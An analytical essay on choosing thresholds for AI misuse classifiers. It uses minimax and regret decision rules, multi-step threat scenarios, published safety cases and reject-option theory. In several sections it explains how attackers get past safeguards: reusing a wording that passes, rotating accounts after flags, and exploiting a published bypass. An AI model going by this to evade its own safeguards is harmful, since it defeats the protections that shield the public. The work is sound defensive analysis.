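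Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is more useful here because it can include a partial judgement. Only the average ratio matters, as before, so the rule gives the threshold that is best for the highest average in the collection. Suppose a developer is at least 90% sure that the ratio is no higher than 100,000 and makes no further judgement about it. The highest possible average is then 0.9 × 100,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 190,000. The resulting threshold flags about 10% of harmless traffic, less than half as much as minimax loss does.

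Ellsberg thought that complete ignorance was rare and that using only the worst case would waste evidence. He suggested taking a weighted average of the expected result under one's best estimate and the worst expected result that still seems reasonable, with the weight on the first equal to one's confidence in the estimate. Suppose the best estimate is the log-uniform distribution, whose average is about 145,000, and the worst reasonable average is 1,000,000. With 75% confidence in the estimate, the service would flag about 14% of harmless traffic.

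Ellsberg considered the objection that the best estimate already allows for bad outcomes, so giving extra weight to the worst case counts them twice. He replied that someone who knows how little an estimate is based on can sensibly prefer options whose results depend less on it. That is reasonable, but the developer still needs a number for confidence in the estimate and can't get one from data or from the rule.

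### Which cost is uncertain

These results assume that a false alarm has a fixed cost and that the cost of a miss is uncertain. In the earlier case where a miss costs $100,000 and a false alarm between 10 cents and $100, the worst case is the most expensive false alarm, and minimax loss gives the highest threshold in the range instead of the lowest:

| Rule | False-alarm rate, miss cost uncertain | Misses a day | False-alarm rate, false-alarm cost uncertain | Misses a day |
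|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax loss | 23% | 1.2 | 0.12% | 51 |
| Minimax regret | 12% | 3.4 | 0.60% | 31 |
| Relative regret | 2.6% | 15 | 2.6% | 15 |

Relative regret gives the same threshold in both cases because the unit of cost cancels in the division. The other two rules require the developer to decide which cost is uncertain, and a range of cost ratios doesn't show that. In *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, Wang and Tang (2012) criticized earlier research for a related problem, which was rescaling every set of costs to make one kind of error cost 1. The rescaling is harmless when the costs are known, but it makes totals from different sets of costs impossible to compare.

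If both costs are uncertain and independent, the worst case for minimax loss is that both are as high as possible. If a false alarm costs between $1 and $32 and a miss costs between $32,000 and $1 million, the ratio of miss cost to false alarm cost again runs from 1,000 to 1,000,000. In the worst case, a false alarm costs $32 and a miss costs $1 million, so the ratio is about 31,000 and the minimax loss rule flags about 3% of harmless traffic.

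Disagreements between experts may not fit this pattern. Suppose one adviser puts a false alarm at $1 and a miss at $1 million, and another puts them at $100 and $100,000. Neither adviser gives the higher figure for both errors. Minimax loss gives a threshold of about 2.12, at which both advisers would calculate a daily cost of about $19 million. A lower threshold would cost more by the second adviser's estimates, and a higher one would cost more by the first's.

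Wang and Tang proved that, however many such estimates there are, the minimax classifier is either the best one for a single estimate or the minimax one for some pair. This is because, for each estimate, total cost falls and then rises along the classifiers that offer the best trade-offs. The highest cost across the estimates is therefore lowest either at the bottom of one estimate's cost curve or where a falling curve crosses a rising one, in which case those two estimates determine the classifier.

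The tests used ten public datasets, with sets of 3, 5, 10 and 20 estimates whose costs were drawn at random between 0 and 10. One method considered only classifiers built for single estimates, a second also considered classifiers built for pairs, and a third optimised against all the estimates together. On the German loan data with 20 estimates, the average total cost on test data was 506 for the first method, 451 for the second and 1,017 for the third. The second method never did significantly worse than either of the others.

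The gain over single estimates was almost guaranteed, since the classifiers available to the method with pairs include all those available to the simpler one. The poor results of optimising against everything at once probably reflect a weak training procedure, as Wang and Tang acknowledge. None of the datasets was more unbalanced than 70 to 30, so the experiments provide little evidence about rare attacks. The theorem is the more useful result, because a safety team with twenty cost estimates can use it to look for the one or two that matter and argue about those.

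### Unknown prevalence

Wang and Tang warn that methods for unknown prevalence don't carry over directly to unknown costs, because the costs of misses and false alarms can both be high at the same time. A rise in prevalence increases the number of misses but reduces the number of false alarms, since a smaller share of requests is harmless.

Suppose the cost ratio R is known and the prevalence p could be anything from 0 to 1. With f for the false-alarm rate and m for the miss rate, the expected cost per request is:

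(1 − p) × f + p × R × m

Plotted against prevalence, this is a straight line from f, when every request is harmless, to R × m, when every request is harmful. The worst case is whichever end is higher. Moving the threshold lowers one end and raises the other, so the classical minimax test makes them equal:

f = R × m

The expected cost is then the same at every prevalence. Wang and Tang describe the best achievable cost as a curve that rises and then falls as prevalence increases. The line for each optimal threshold is tangent to this curve. The minimax test's line is the horizontal tangent at the top, where prevalence is least favourable.

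In the numerical example, this test flags about 60% of harmless traffic even at a cost ratio of 1,000. The least favourable prevalence is about 16%, and no operator of an ordinary service would expect one request in six to be an attack. The test makes sense only if prevalence could realistically be that high.

The worst-case threshold is much higher when prevalence has a known upper limit. If prevalence is at most 1 in 10,000, the worst case is that limit, and the threshold at a cost ratio of 1,000 rises to 2.27, which flags 1.2% of harmless traffic. A developer can check the limit by having reviewers read about 30,000 randomly chosen requests. If they find no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident that prevalence is below 1 in 10,000, provided they would recognise an attack.

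### A choice no probabilities would justify

Critics of these rules argue that ignoring probabilities leads to choices that nobody with probabilities would make. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give a small example with three options and three scenarios:

| Option | Cost in scenario A | Cost in scenario B | Cost in scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
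| X | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Z | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In each scenario, at least one option has zero cost, so each option's regret equals its cost. X has the lowest maximum cost, 4, so it is the minimax choice for both cost and regret. X has a lower expected cost than Z only if scenario A has a probability of at least 75%, but then Y has a far lower expected cost than X. So no assignment of probabilities gives X the lowest expected cost.

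This can't happen in the numerical example, because every threshold between 0.73 and 3.04 is the best one for some cost ratio. It could happen if a company had to choose among a few finished guardrails with fixed thresholds. One of them might be a compromise that isn't the best at any cost ratio but has the smallest maximum regret. A defender of the regret rule would say that its purpose is to avoid large mistakes, and that such a compromise does avoid them. That is a fair reply if the decision maker has no idea how likely the scenarios are, but not if there is good evidence about their likelihood.

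*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) discusses a further problem with rules that use only the best and worst cases. Hurwicz derived such rules from mild-looking axioms. Two of these are that it doesn't matter which scenario produces which result, and that merging scenarios with identical results changes nothing. Suppose one option has a bad result in two scenarios and a good result in a third, while another has the same bad result in one scenario and the same good result in the other two. After merging, each option has one bad scenario and one good one, so the axioms imply indifference between them. But if the scenario where the second option turns out badly is one where the first does too, the second is never worse and is better in one scenario.

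### Dependence on the assumed range

Rules without probabilities still need a range, and their answers can depend heavily on it. These are the false-alarm rates in the numerical example when the cost of a miss is uncertain:

| Range of cost ratios | Minimax loss | Minimax regret | Relative regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 23% | 12% | 2.6% |
| 100 to 1,000,000 | 23% | 12% | 0.7% |
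| 1,000 to 10,000,000 | 51% | 31% | 6.7% |

Minimax loss and minimax regret depend almost entirely on the upper limit of the ratio, while relative regret depends on both the upper and lower limits. Under any of the three rules, a safety team could more than double the number of refusals by persuading its colleagues to consider a ratio of 10 million, without showing that such a ratio was likely.

Anderson and Zachary examined how the operator of Great Britain's electricity system used minimax regret to recommend how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. The operator considered 19 scenarios, but the recommendation depended on only the two most extreme. In 2021, a government-appointed panel of experts expressed concern about how extreme the deciding scenarios were. Anderson and Zachary conclude that minimax regret largely replaces the difficulty of finding probabilities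 with the difficulty of choosing extreme scenarios.

Their remedy is to allow some statements about probability, for instance that an extreme scenario is less likely than the ordinary one it is based on. The earlier judgement that the ratio is at least 90% likely to be no higher than 100,000 works the same way. Defenders can also correctly point out that the upper limit largely determines averages too, but someone who averages can reduce the influence of the top of the range by assigning it a low probability. Under a pure worst-case rule, the only way to reduce its influence is to exclude it.

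### Irrelevant options

Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available, so adding an option can change the choice even if nobody takes the new option. Suppose a supplier offers the service in the numerical example a second guardrail that catches every attack but flags 24% of harmless requests. At a cost ratio of 1,000,000, this guardrail is better than any threshold on the original classifier. At 1,000, its regret is equivalent to about 2.3 million false alarms a day, so the service rejects it under this rule. But the guardrail still lowers the best achievable cost at the top of the range, which raises the original classifier's regret there. To reduce that regret, the service lowers the original classifier's threshold from 1.18 to 1.01 and flags 16% of harmless requests instead of 12%.

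The statistician Chernoff considered this a very serious objection in 1954. Anderson and Zachary show that the problem is hard to avoid. If a rule combines regrets reasonably smoothly, and its preference between two options never depends on a third, then it amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. They also warn that firms bidding for a contract could exploit the problem by adding an artificial option. Measuring regret against the median option instead of the best would make this harder.

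Manski replies that breaking the axiom matters only if it leads to bad choices, and that when minimax regret picks a single option, no other option is at least as good in every case and better in some. *Maximin Safety* (2015) adds that dominated options, which are no better than an existing one in any scenario, can't change the choice. A supplier therefore can't shift the threshold by offering a product that is no better than an existing one at any cost ratio. These replies make the rule defensible, but a developer still has to decide which alternatives to count. A simple precaution is to measure regret only against other thresholds on the same classifier.

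Relative regret has a similar problem with harm that the classifier can't prevent. Suppose another 50 attacks a day reach the model by a route the classifier doesn't cover. At any given cost ratio, they add the same amount to every threshold's cost, so the minimax regret threshold doesn't change. But the extra harm shrinks the percentage differences between thresholds, particularly at high ratios. The threshold that minimizes maximum relative regret now flags about 0.9% of harmless requests instead of 2.6%, although the other route gives the developer no good reason to relax this safeguard.

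### Caution about which error

In the numerical example, the minimax loss rule flags 2.3 million harmless requests a day to catch all but about one of the 100 attacks. If the true cost ratio is 1,000, the resulting loss is 37 times that of the best threshold. The users whose requests are flagged may include nurses asking about overdoses and engineers trying to repair a vulnerability. When the uncertain cost is that of a false alarm, the same rule lets half the attacks through, although people often defend worst-case rules as cautious.

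Savage called worst-case reasoning "ultrapessimistic". As Manski explains, he objected that the rule can ignore any amount of relevant evidence. In a trial of two medical treatments, for example, it can lead to the same choice whatever the results.

Regret does better on this point. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends it partly because it treats the two kinds of error symmetrically. In a choice between two treatments, regret is the probability of choosing the wrong one multiplied by how much worse it is. Conventional hypothesis tests have the same weakness as a false-alarm budget, because they limit one kind of error and ignore how much either kind matters.

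There is a little evidence that minimax regret also gives better results on average. Anderson and Zachary simulated choices among three options in two equally likely scenarios, with every cost drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 with minimax regret and 0.343 with minimax cost. The difference is only about 4%, and real costs don't follow this distribution.

Minimax regret is symmetric in that it weighs false alarms and misses in a common unit, but the threshold it gives depends on which cost is uncertain. In the numerical example, the threshold is 1.18 when the cost of a miss is uncertain and 2.51 when the cost of a false alarm is uncertain. For AI misuse, the harm from a miss is less certain than the cost of a false alarm, which supports the lower threshold if the top of the range for that harm is credible.

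The economics paper *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability distribution that a person considers possible, and subjectively rational if its worst expected result across those distributions is at least as good as the alternative's. Lowering the threshold from 3.72 to 3.04 is objectively rational because it reduces the cost at every ratio from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Lowering it further, from 3.04 to 0.73, is only subjectively rational. A developer can defend the first change to anyone who accepts that range of ratios, but can defend the second only to people who also accept judging each threshold by its worst case.

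## Working back from threat scenarios

A developer who can't put a price on a missed attack may still know a good deal about how an attack would unfold. Someone who wants to make a weapon or break into a hospital's network needs particular kinds of help from the model, often many times over. The developer can decide how rarely such a project should succeed and work back from there to a threshold:

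1. Name an actor and a goal, such as a lone novice who wants to make a biological weapon.
2. List what the actor needs from the model.
3. Decide which of those steps the classifier must interrupt.
4. Work out what share of harmful requests it has to catch for the project to fail often enough.
5. Find the thresholds that catch that share, and check whether the false alarms are bearable.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recommends a similar starting point in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It advises developers to turn a rule such as "users may not carry out cyberattacks" into a requirement for their safeguards, and to state which threat actors they have in mind.

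Evidence for the second step comes partly from uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model. The results depend on who takes part, since a biology graduate needs less help than a novice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends recruiting non-experts who resemble realistic attackers and giving them realistic resources. Automated tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out, they poorly represent the back-and-forth of real misuse.

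The third step depends on how the parts of an attack combine. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the probabilities of steps that an attacker must complete. Where any one of several routes is enough, they calculate 1 minus the probability that all of them fail. Suppose an attacker has two ways into a network, each with a 30% chance of working, and then a 50% chance of taking control of it. The chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%, so the whole attack succeeds about 26% of the time. A guardrail that blocks one of the ways in lowers this to 15%, and a guardrail that blocks the final step lowers it to zero.

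### Ten answers from one account

In the numerical example, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means missing 54% of harmful requests. That looks like a bad guardrail. But suppose a project needs ten harmful answers and the first flag ends the actor's access. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that all ten requests get through is:

0.536^10 ≈ 0.2%

So about one project in 500 finishes, although most single requests succeed.

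The share of projects that finish depends heavily on how many answers each one needs. About 4% finish if they need five answers, and 15% if they need three. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) estimates that a novice would need dozens to make a biological weapon, but a fraudster may need only one good phishing email.

It is even more sensitive to independence. An attacker who finds a wording that the classifier doesn't recognise will naturally use it again. In the extreme case, every request in a project gets the same score, so a project that gets its first request through gets all ten through, and 54% of projects finish. Real attackers probably fall somewhere in between. Keeping the same bell curve for single requests, but letting the scores within a project be correlated, gives:

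| Correlation between the scores in one project | Projects that finish |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 54% |

Multiplying the steps is still correct if each probability accounts for the earlier successes. At a correlation of 0.5, a project whose first nine requests got through has about a 92% chance of getting the tenth through, because nine successes are good evidence that the wording works. Using 54% for every step is a mistake. A developer can check for this mistake by having red teams attempt whole projects instead of testing the classifier on unrelated single requests.

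Ending access at the first flag also cuts off some harmless users. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 100 harmless requests has a 9.5% chance of being flagged at least once. If the service waits for a second flag, that user's chance of losing access falls to about 0.5%, while the share of harmful projects that finish rises from 0.2% to 1.1%. That seems a good tradeoff. However, these figures again assume that errors are independent. False alarms cluster too, so a toxicologist whose ordinary questions look alarming could get two flags in a morning.

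### Repeat accounts

Losing an account matters only if the actor can't easily get another. Suppose the actor keeps earlier answers and switches to a new account after each flag. An actor with k accounts finishes the project by getting ten answers before the kth flag. If misses are independent, 1.1% of projects finish with two accounts, 14% with five and 62% with ten.

These figures assume that the answers remain useful after an account closes, which is usually the case. If the actor had to start again after every flag, ten accounts would raise the share of finished projects only to about 2%. More projects finish than these figures indicate if an actor can try a different wording on each account and keep using one that works. With three accounts and wordings that pass or fail independently, 90% of projects finish.

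A classifier with a fixed threshold can therefore stop almost every project or almost none, depending on how hard it is to open an account. Identity checks may do more good than a lower threshold, without flagging additional harmless requests.

### From a requirement to a threshold

Now suppose the developer decides that at most 1% of these ten-answer projects may finish. The highest threshold that meets this requirement depends on which of the assumptions above is true:

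| Assumption | Highest allowed miss rate | Threshold | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account, independent misses | 63% | 3.33 | 0.04% | 4,300 |
| Five accounts, independent misses | 37% | 2.67 | 0.37% | 37,000 |
| Ten accounts, independent misses | 25% | 2.34 | 0.97% | 97,000 |
| One account, correlation of 0.5 | 21% | 2.21 | 1.4% | 140,000 |
| One account, same score every time | 1% | 0.67 | 25% | 2.5 million |

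A developer with a false-alarm budget of 0.1% meets the requirement only under the first assumption. Under the last, hardly any service could tolerate so many false alarms, so it is more sensible to leave the threshold unchanged and retrain the classifier on the single repeated wording that gets through. A cost-ratio calculation would still have produced a threshold, but it would not have revealed that this wording was the problem.

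### A published safety case

Developers and governments increasingly put this kind of reasoning into safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the first, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to help. A classifier's threshold matters only in the second, where the model is capable enough and the developer argues that the safeguards keep the risk tolerably low.

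*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public example of the second kind. It aims to show that a hypothetical company's AI assistant, with its safeguards, adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm. It considers novices who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

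Their model needs these inputs:

- a, the expected number of attempts a year, and D, the expected damage from a successful one, both estimated by experts.
- The distribution of time that novices are willing to invest in an attempt, also from experts.
- p(t), the probability that an attempt succeeds after t days of work. Experts estimate one curve for a world without the assistant. A second curve, for the assistant with no safeguards, also draws on tests of its dangerous capabilities.
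- Q, the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day without safeguards in the way.
- E(r), the time it takes to get r harmful requests past the safeguards, which the company measures with a red team.

Expected harm in any of these worlds is a × D × the average of p(t) over the time that novices invest. The safeguards come in by shifting the curve:

p with safeguards (r / Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r / Q)

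Suppose a novice needs answers to 50 requests and makes two a week, so the work takes 25 weeks with an unprotected assistant. If getting those 50 requests past the safeguards takes another 15 weeks, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 40 weeks. The safeguards reduce risk because many novices will give up before then.

The red team's measurements are the most practical part. Each member works through a set of harmful requests written by threat experts, and the company records how many the member fulfils over time. Banning members who trip the safeguards would slow the test down, so the company tells them they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. This deals with repeat accounts more realistically than assuming a fixed number of accounts, because a determined actor can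 always take the time to get another.

The classifier's threshold affects only E(r) in this model. A company could measure E(r) at several thresholds and choose the highest threshold that keeps the added harm within its limit. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as a step towards setting such limits on measured effectiveness.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden collapse, in which somebody publishes a method that defeats every safeguard. With their example inputs, risk took three months to exceed the limit because novices needed time to make use of the method, so a company that promised to respond within one month would be in time. Clymer and colleagues made up these inputs, however, and say that harms which take only a few days are an open problem.

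### The weakest assumptions in the safety case

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model, "some of which are false", but argue that a company can make each one err on the side of caution. Two look especially weak. The first is that the number of attempts is fixed. People who would never otherwise have tried might do so because the assistant is capable or because they hear of a way around its safeguards. The second is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long the work takes. This is hard to apply to a novice who could never have finished alone, however long they spent.

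The estimate also assumes that attempts are independent. But a published bypass helps many people at once, so even if the average is right, several successes in the same year are more likely than independence implies.

This safety case also requires the company to estimate D, the harm from a success in deaths or dollars, and to decide how much expected harm is acceptable. The company could instead require its safeguards to remove 95% of the risk that the assistant adds. It could set that target without estimating the number of attempts or the damage, because the added harm with safeguards and the added harm without them are both proportional to a × D, which cancels when one is divided by the other. Without those estimates, though, the company wouldn't know whether the remaining 5% was large or small.

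Clymer and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and warn against relying on it when the conclusion depends on its details. They add that the approach is hard to justify where a few requests are enough to do serious harm. The multi-step calculation is also least reassuring in those cases.

### Risk models and the law

More recent work applies the same reasoning to deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to express three companies' differing definitions of dangerous capability in one unit. For each pathway, they multiply the expected number of attacks a year by the probability of success and the harm per success. They then adjust for how the company releases the model, since anyone can strip the safeguards from a model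 whose weights are public.

For cyberattacks, this produced numbers, although the authors set most of the inputs themselves for illustration. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. This negative result is useful because catastrophic misuse of biology is the reason people most often give for strict classifiers. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, by an outside reader of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, likewise found that the report treated chemical and biological weapons less formally than misalignment.

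Existing laws can help somewhat with the first step, naming the harm. Anterola and colleagues note that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer can use those figures to decide which scenarios to list. But the developer can't work out a threshold without also knowing how likely such an event is, which the figures don't establish.

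### What experts can and can't estimate

The best argument for using scenarios is that they raise questions experts can answer. A virologist has no special knowledge of how many blocked students are worth one missed request, but may know which laboratory steps beginners fail at. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks and asked nine security experts to estimate how AI would change each factor in one of them. The experts disagreed far more about quantities (the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage) than about the probability that a step would succeed. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a damage estimate has no upper limit. Still, a cost ratio depends on those quantities, and calculating how many projects finish doesn't require them.

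Experts can also challenge one step without rejecting the rest. To test their method, Murray and colleagues asked a security expert to review twelve probabilities, after secretly replacing three of them and their stated reasons with false ones. The expert objected to all three. This is only mildly encouraging, since the test involved one expert and three planted errors, but it is hard to imagine anyone catching a false cost ratio in the same way.

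For some decisions, it may be enough to rank harms without estimating how much worse one is than another. If a developer thinks a pandemic is worse than a stolen database, and the current threshold lets similar shares of projects aimed at each harm finish, the developer can reasonably strengthen the biology safeguards first. But a ranking isn't enough to decide when to stop strengthening them.

The estimates remain rough, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The work is also slow, as a single model can take an expert up to a month of part-time effort. A long argument can also be less certain than any of its parts. If a safety case rests on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines how to account for such doubts when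 judging the main claim, so that a tidy structure doesn't lead readers to overestimate the strength of the conclusion.

### Scenarios nobody listed

A threshold set to stop every listed scenario may not stop one that was left off the list, and the lists have to be short. Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations of attacker, target and type of attack in cybersecurity alone, then narrowed them down using past incidents and plausibility. They acknowledge that this favours familiar attacks over less familiar ones, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars. They think the bias is acceptable over the next twelve months, which seems reasonable for a forecast of total damage but less so for a safeguard against rare disasters. Their calculations also leave out the usual allowance for ways an attack could succeed that nobody has modelled.

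Anthropic's experience shows how easily a company can overlook threats from its own contractors. Its February 2026 report listed eight ways an attacker might get sustained help with a biological weapon. One is redacted, and none of the other seven mentions the contractors who rate the company's models. During that period, The Next Web reports, contractors were using the models with no bioweapon classifiers running. Roughly 50,000 people had this access, and many of the vendors who vetted them couldn't have screened out even fairly basic threats.

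Vivid scenarios get too much attention because they are detailed. Each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. A plot with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has a 33% chance of happening as told. Real cases don't fully correct for this, because the memorable ones get written up. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 threat report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. They are good evidence that a kind of attack is possible, but not of how common it is.

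### The judgement in "often enough"

Setting the requirement for a scenario also involves an implicit judgement about costs, because the calculation can't determine whether 1% or 0.1% of projects may finish. In the simplest case, with one account and independent misses, suppose one project begins each year. Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.1% would add about 9,100 false alarms a day, or 3.3 million a year, and would prevent 0.009 finished projects a year. That is about 370 million false alarms for each finished project prevented.

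A developer who stays at 1% therefore treats a finished project as less bad than 370 million false alarms. At $1 per false alarm, that is $370 million, well below the $1 billion in the two state laws. If a finished project would do about $1 billion in damage, the 1% limit is too loose. If projects begin only once in ten years, the figure rises to $3.7 billion and the limit may be too strict.

Defenders of the method can reply that people find it easier to discuss how many weapons projects can be allowed to succeed than how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one miss. If so, the requirement is a good starting point for discussing how to weigh the two errors, as long as someone then calculates how many false alarms it implies for each miss prevented.

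### Searching many scenarios

Robust decision making is a related but more systematic method. Planners developed it for problems such as water supply and energy, where they face deep uncertainty. Shavazipour and Stewart (2023), in *A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework…*, define this as uncertainty so great that nobody can be confident of the probabilities. Analysts simulate a proposed policy under many combinations of assumptions and look for those in which it does badly. They list the possible states of the world without ranking them by likelihood (*What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?*, 2023). The search for failures is called scenario discovery, and *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes it as finding the inputs for which a policy does worse than the alternatives.

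A very small version for the numerical example varies the number of answers a project needs and the number of accounts the actor can get. With the threshold at 3.09 and independent misses, these shares of projects finish:

| Answers needed | 1 account | 5 accounts | 10 accounts | 20 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 83% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 14% | 62% | 99% |
| 30 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0.2% | 18% |

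If the limit is 1%, the threshold fails in eight of the twelve scenarios. It is adequate only in the four where the actor needs many more answers than they have accounts. The developer learns more from this pattern than from the single scenario about ten answers, because it shows which facts to find out. Lowering the threshold to 2.34 makes it adequate in three more scenarios but raises false alarms from 10,000 to 97,000 a day. It still fails whenever three answers are enough. To pass in all twelve, the threshold would have to fall to about 0.96, which flags 17% of harmless requests. A developer who required this would again be judging by the worst case.

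A real search would add correlated misses, changes in traffic and different kinds of attacker, and would cover thousands of combinations. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists the computing effort as a drawback of this approach. It also notes that small sets of narrative scenarios explore very little of the uncertainty, although policymakers find them easier to follow. For a classifier with a simple score, the search needs little computing, and the main constraint is the time experts have to judge which ranges are realistic.

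A computer search treats every combination of factors the same way, which reduces the influence of vivid stories, but it can only combine factors that somebody has thought to include. The share of scenarios in which a threshold fails depends on which scenarios are listed, so it is not a probability of failure. Adding a row for projects that need 100 answers would make the threshold of 3.09 pass in eight scenarios out of sixteen instead of four out of twelve, without making anyone safer.

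## Choosing what happens after a flag

The calculations so far treat every false alarm as equally harmful, although the harm depends on what the service does with the flagged request. A student may lose months of work if the service closes their account, but only ten seconds if it runs a second check. A developer therefore has to choose the threshold and the response together.

As before, q is the probability of harm and a miss costs R units, but one unit is now the cost of wrongly refusing a harmless request. Let h be what a response costs a harmless user in those units, and let e be the share of the harm that it prevents when the request is harmful. The response is better than doing nothing when:

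q / (1 − q) ≥ h / (e × R)

This is the earlier rule with R replaced by R × e / h. If R is 10,000 in the numerical example, the best threshold for refusals is 2.27, which flags 1.2% of harmless requests. If sending a request to a weaker model is a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal and prevents 80% as much harm, the effective ratio is 80,000. The threshold falls to 1.57 and flags 5.8% of harmless requests. If a ban is 1,000 times as bad for a harmless user as a refusal and prevents ten times as much harm, because it also stops later requests, the effective ratio is 100. The threshold rises to 3.80 and flags 0.007%.

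### The range of responses

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Effect on a harmful user |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Some privacy, if anyone reads the log | Gets the answer, but may lose the account later |
| Warning | Brief annoyance or worry | May stop a casual user, but tells a determined one which wording to avoid |
| Second check | A short delay and a small chance of refusal | Gets no answer if the second check works |
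| Human review before the answer | A long delay, and a stranger reads the conversation | Gets no answer if the reviewer notices the harm |
| Fallback to a weaker model | A worse answer | Gets only the help that the weaker model can give |
| Refusal | No answer | Has to reword the request or go elsewhere |
| Account ban | No service until an appeal succeeds | Has to get another account |

The harm from a false alarm can also depend on how many came before it. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI delays answers to certain cybersecurity and biology requests while an automated check runs. The user may be able to retry with a faster but less capable model instead of waiting. If an account sends many requests that look risky, OpenAI may temporarily apply these checks to all its requests, whatever their subject.

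A suspension can affect people who sent nothing suspicious. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may suspend a whole organisation's access to certain models if it hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier. With identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. This reduces the harm from a false alarm without changing the classifier.

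Fallbacks also have a downside beyond the flagged request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that after one fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Still, a fallback is mild enough that Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier.

Anthropic's billing rules are a small example of matching a response to the false-alarm rate. To discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, the company charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output. It does this only in categories where it has measured few false alarms, which include biology but not cybersecurity.

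### Two thresholds instead of one

A service with three possible responses needs two thresholds. The standard theory comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which studied classifiers that can decline to decide. Declining is called the reject option, a confusing name here because a "rejected" request is passed to another person or system for a decision, not refused.

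Chow's cost model assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong decision and a penalty of c to declining. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that the best strategy is to decline whenever the expected penalty for deciding is above c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. The classifier calls an item harmless if its probability of harm is below c, calls it harmful if the probability is above 1 − c, and declines in between. If c is 0.2, the classifier declines when the probability of harm is between 20% and 80%.

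A guardrail needs a more general version, because a miss and a false alarm have different costs and the middle response may fail. The expected costs of the three choices are:

- Allow: q × R
- Middle response: (1 − q) × h + q × (1 − e) × R
- Refuse: 1 − q

Comparing the middle response with each of the others gives two thresholds on the odds of harm, q / (1 − q):

- allow when the odds are below h / (e × R)
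- refuse when the odds are above (1 − h) / ((1 − e) × R)
- use the middle response in between

Doctors have a similar rule for deciding whether to test a patient. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a "testing" threshold, below which doctors should withhold treatment, and a "test-treatment" threshold, above which they should treat without testing. Both thresholds depend on how reliable and how risky the test is.

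These formulas assume calibrated probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

A middle band also catches only one kind of doubtful case, the ambiguous item that resembles both classes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these from novel items, which resemble nothing in the training data. An unfamiliar attack may get a very low score and be allowed through. To catch it, a developer would need a separate measure of how unusual a request is.

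### A second check in the numerical example

Suppose the service can send requests to a stronger classifier. Each check costs 1% as much as a wrongful refusal, counting both delay and computing. The stronger classifier wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests and catches 99% of harmful ones, and its errors are unrelated to the first classifier's scores. So h is 0.02 and e is 0.99. These are the best thresholds at either end of the range of cost ratios:

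| | Cost ratio 1,000 | Cost ratio 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow below a score of | 1.73 | −0.57 |
| Refuse without a check above | 4.56 | 2.26 |
| Requests checked | 4% | 70% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.04% | 1.9% |
| Harmless requests refused with one threshold | 0.12% | 23% |
| Misses a day | 11 | 0.25 |
| Misses a day with one threshold | 51 | 1.2 |

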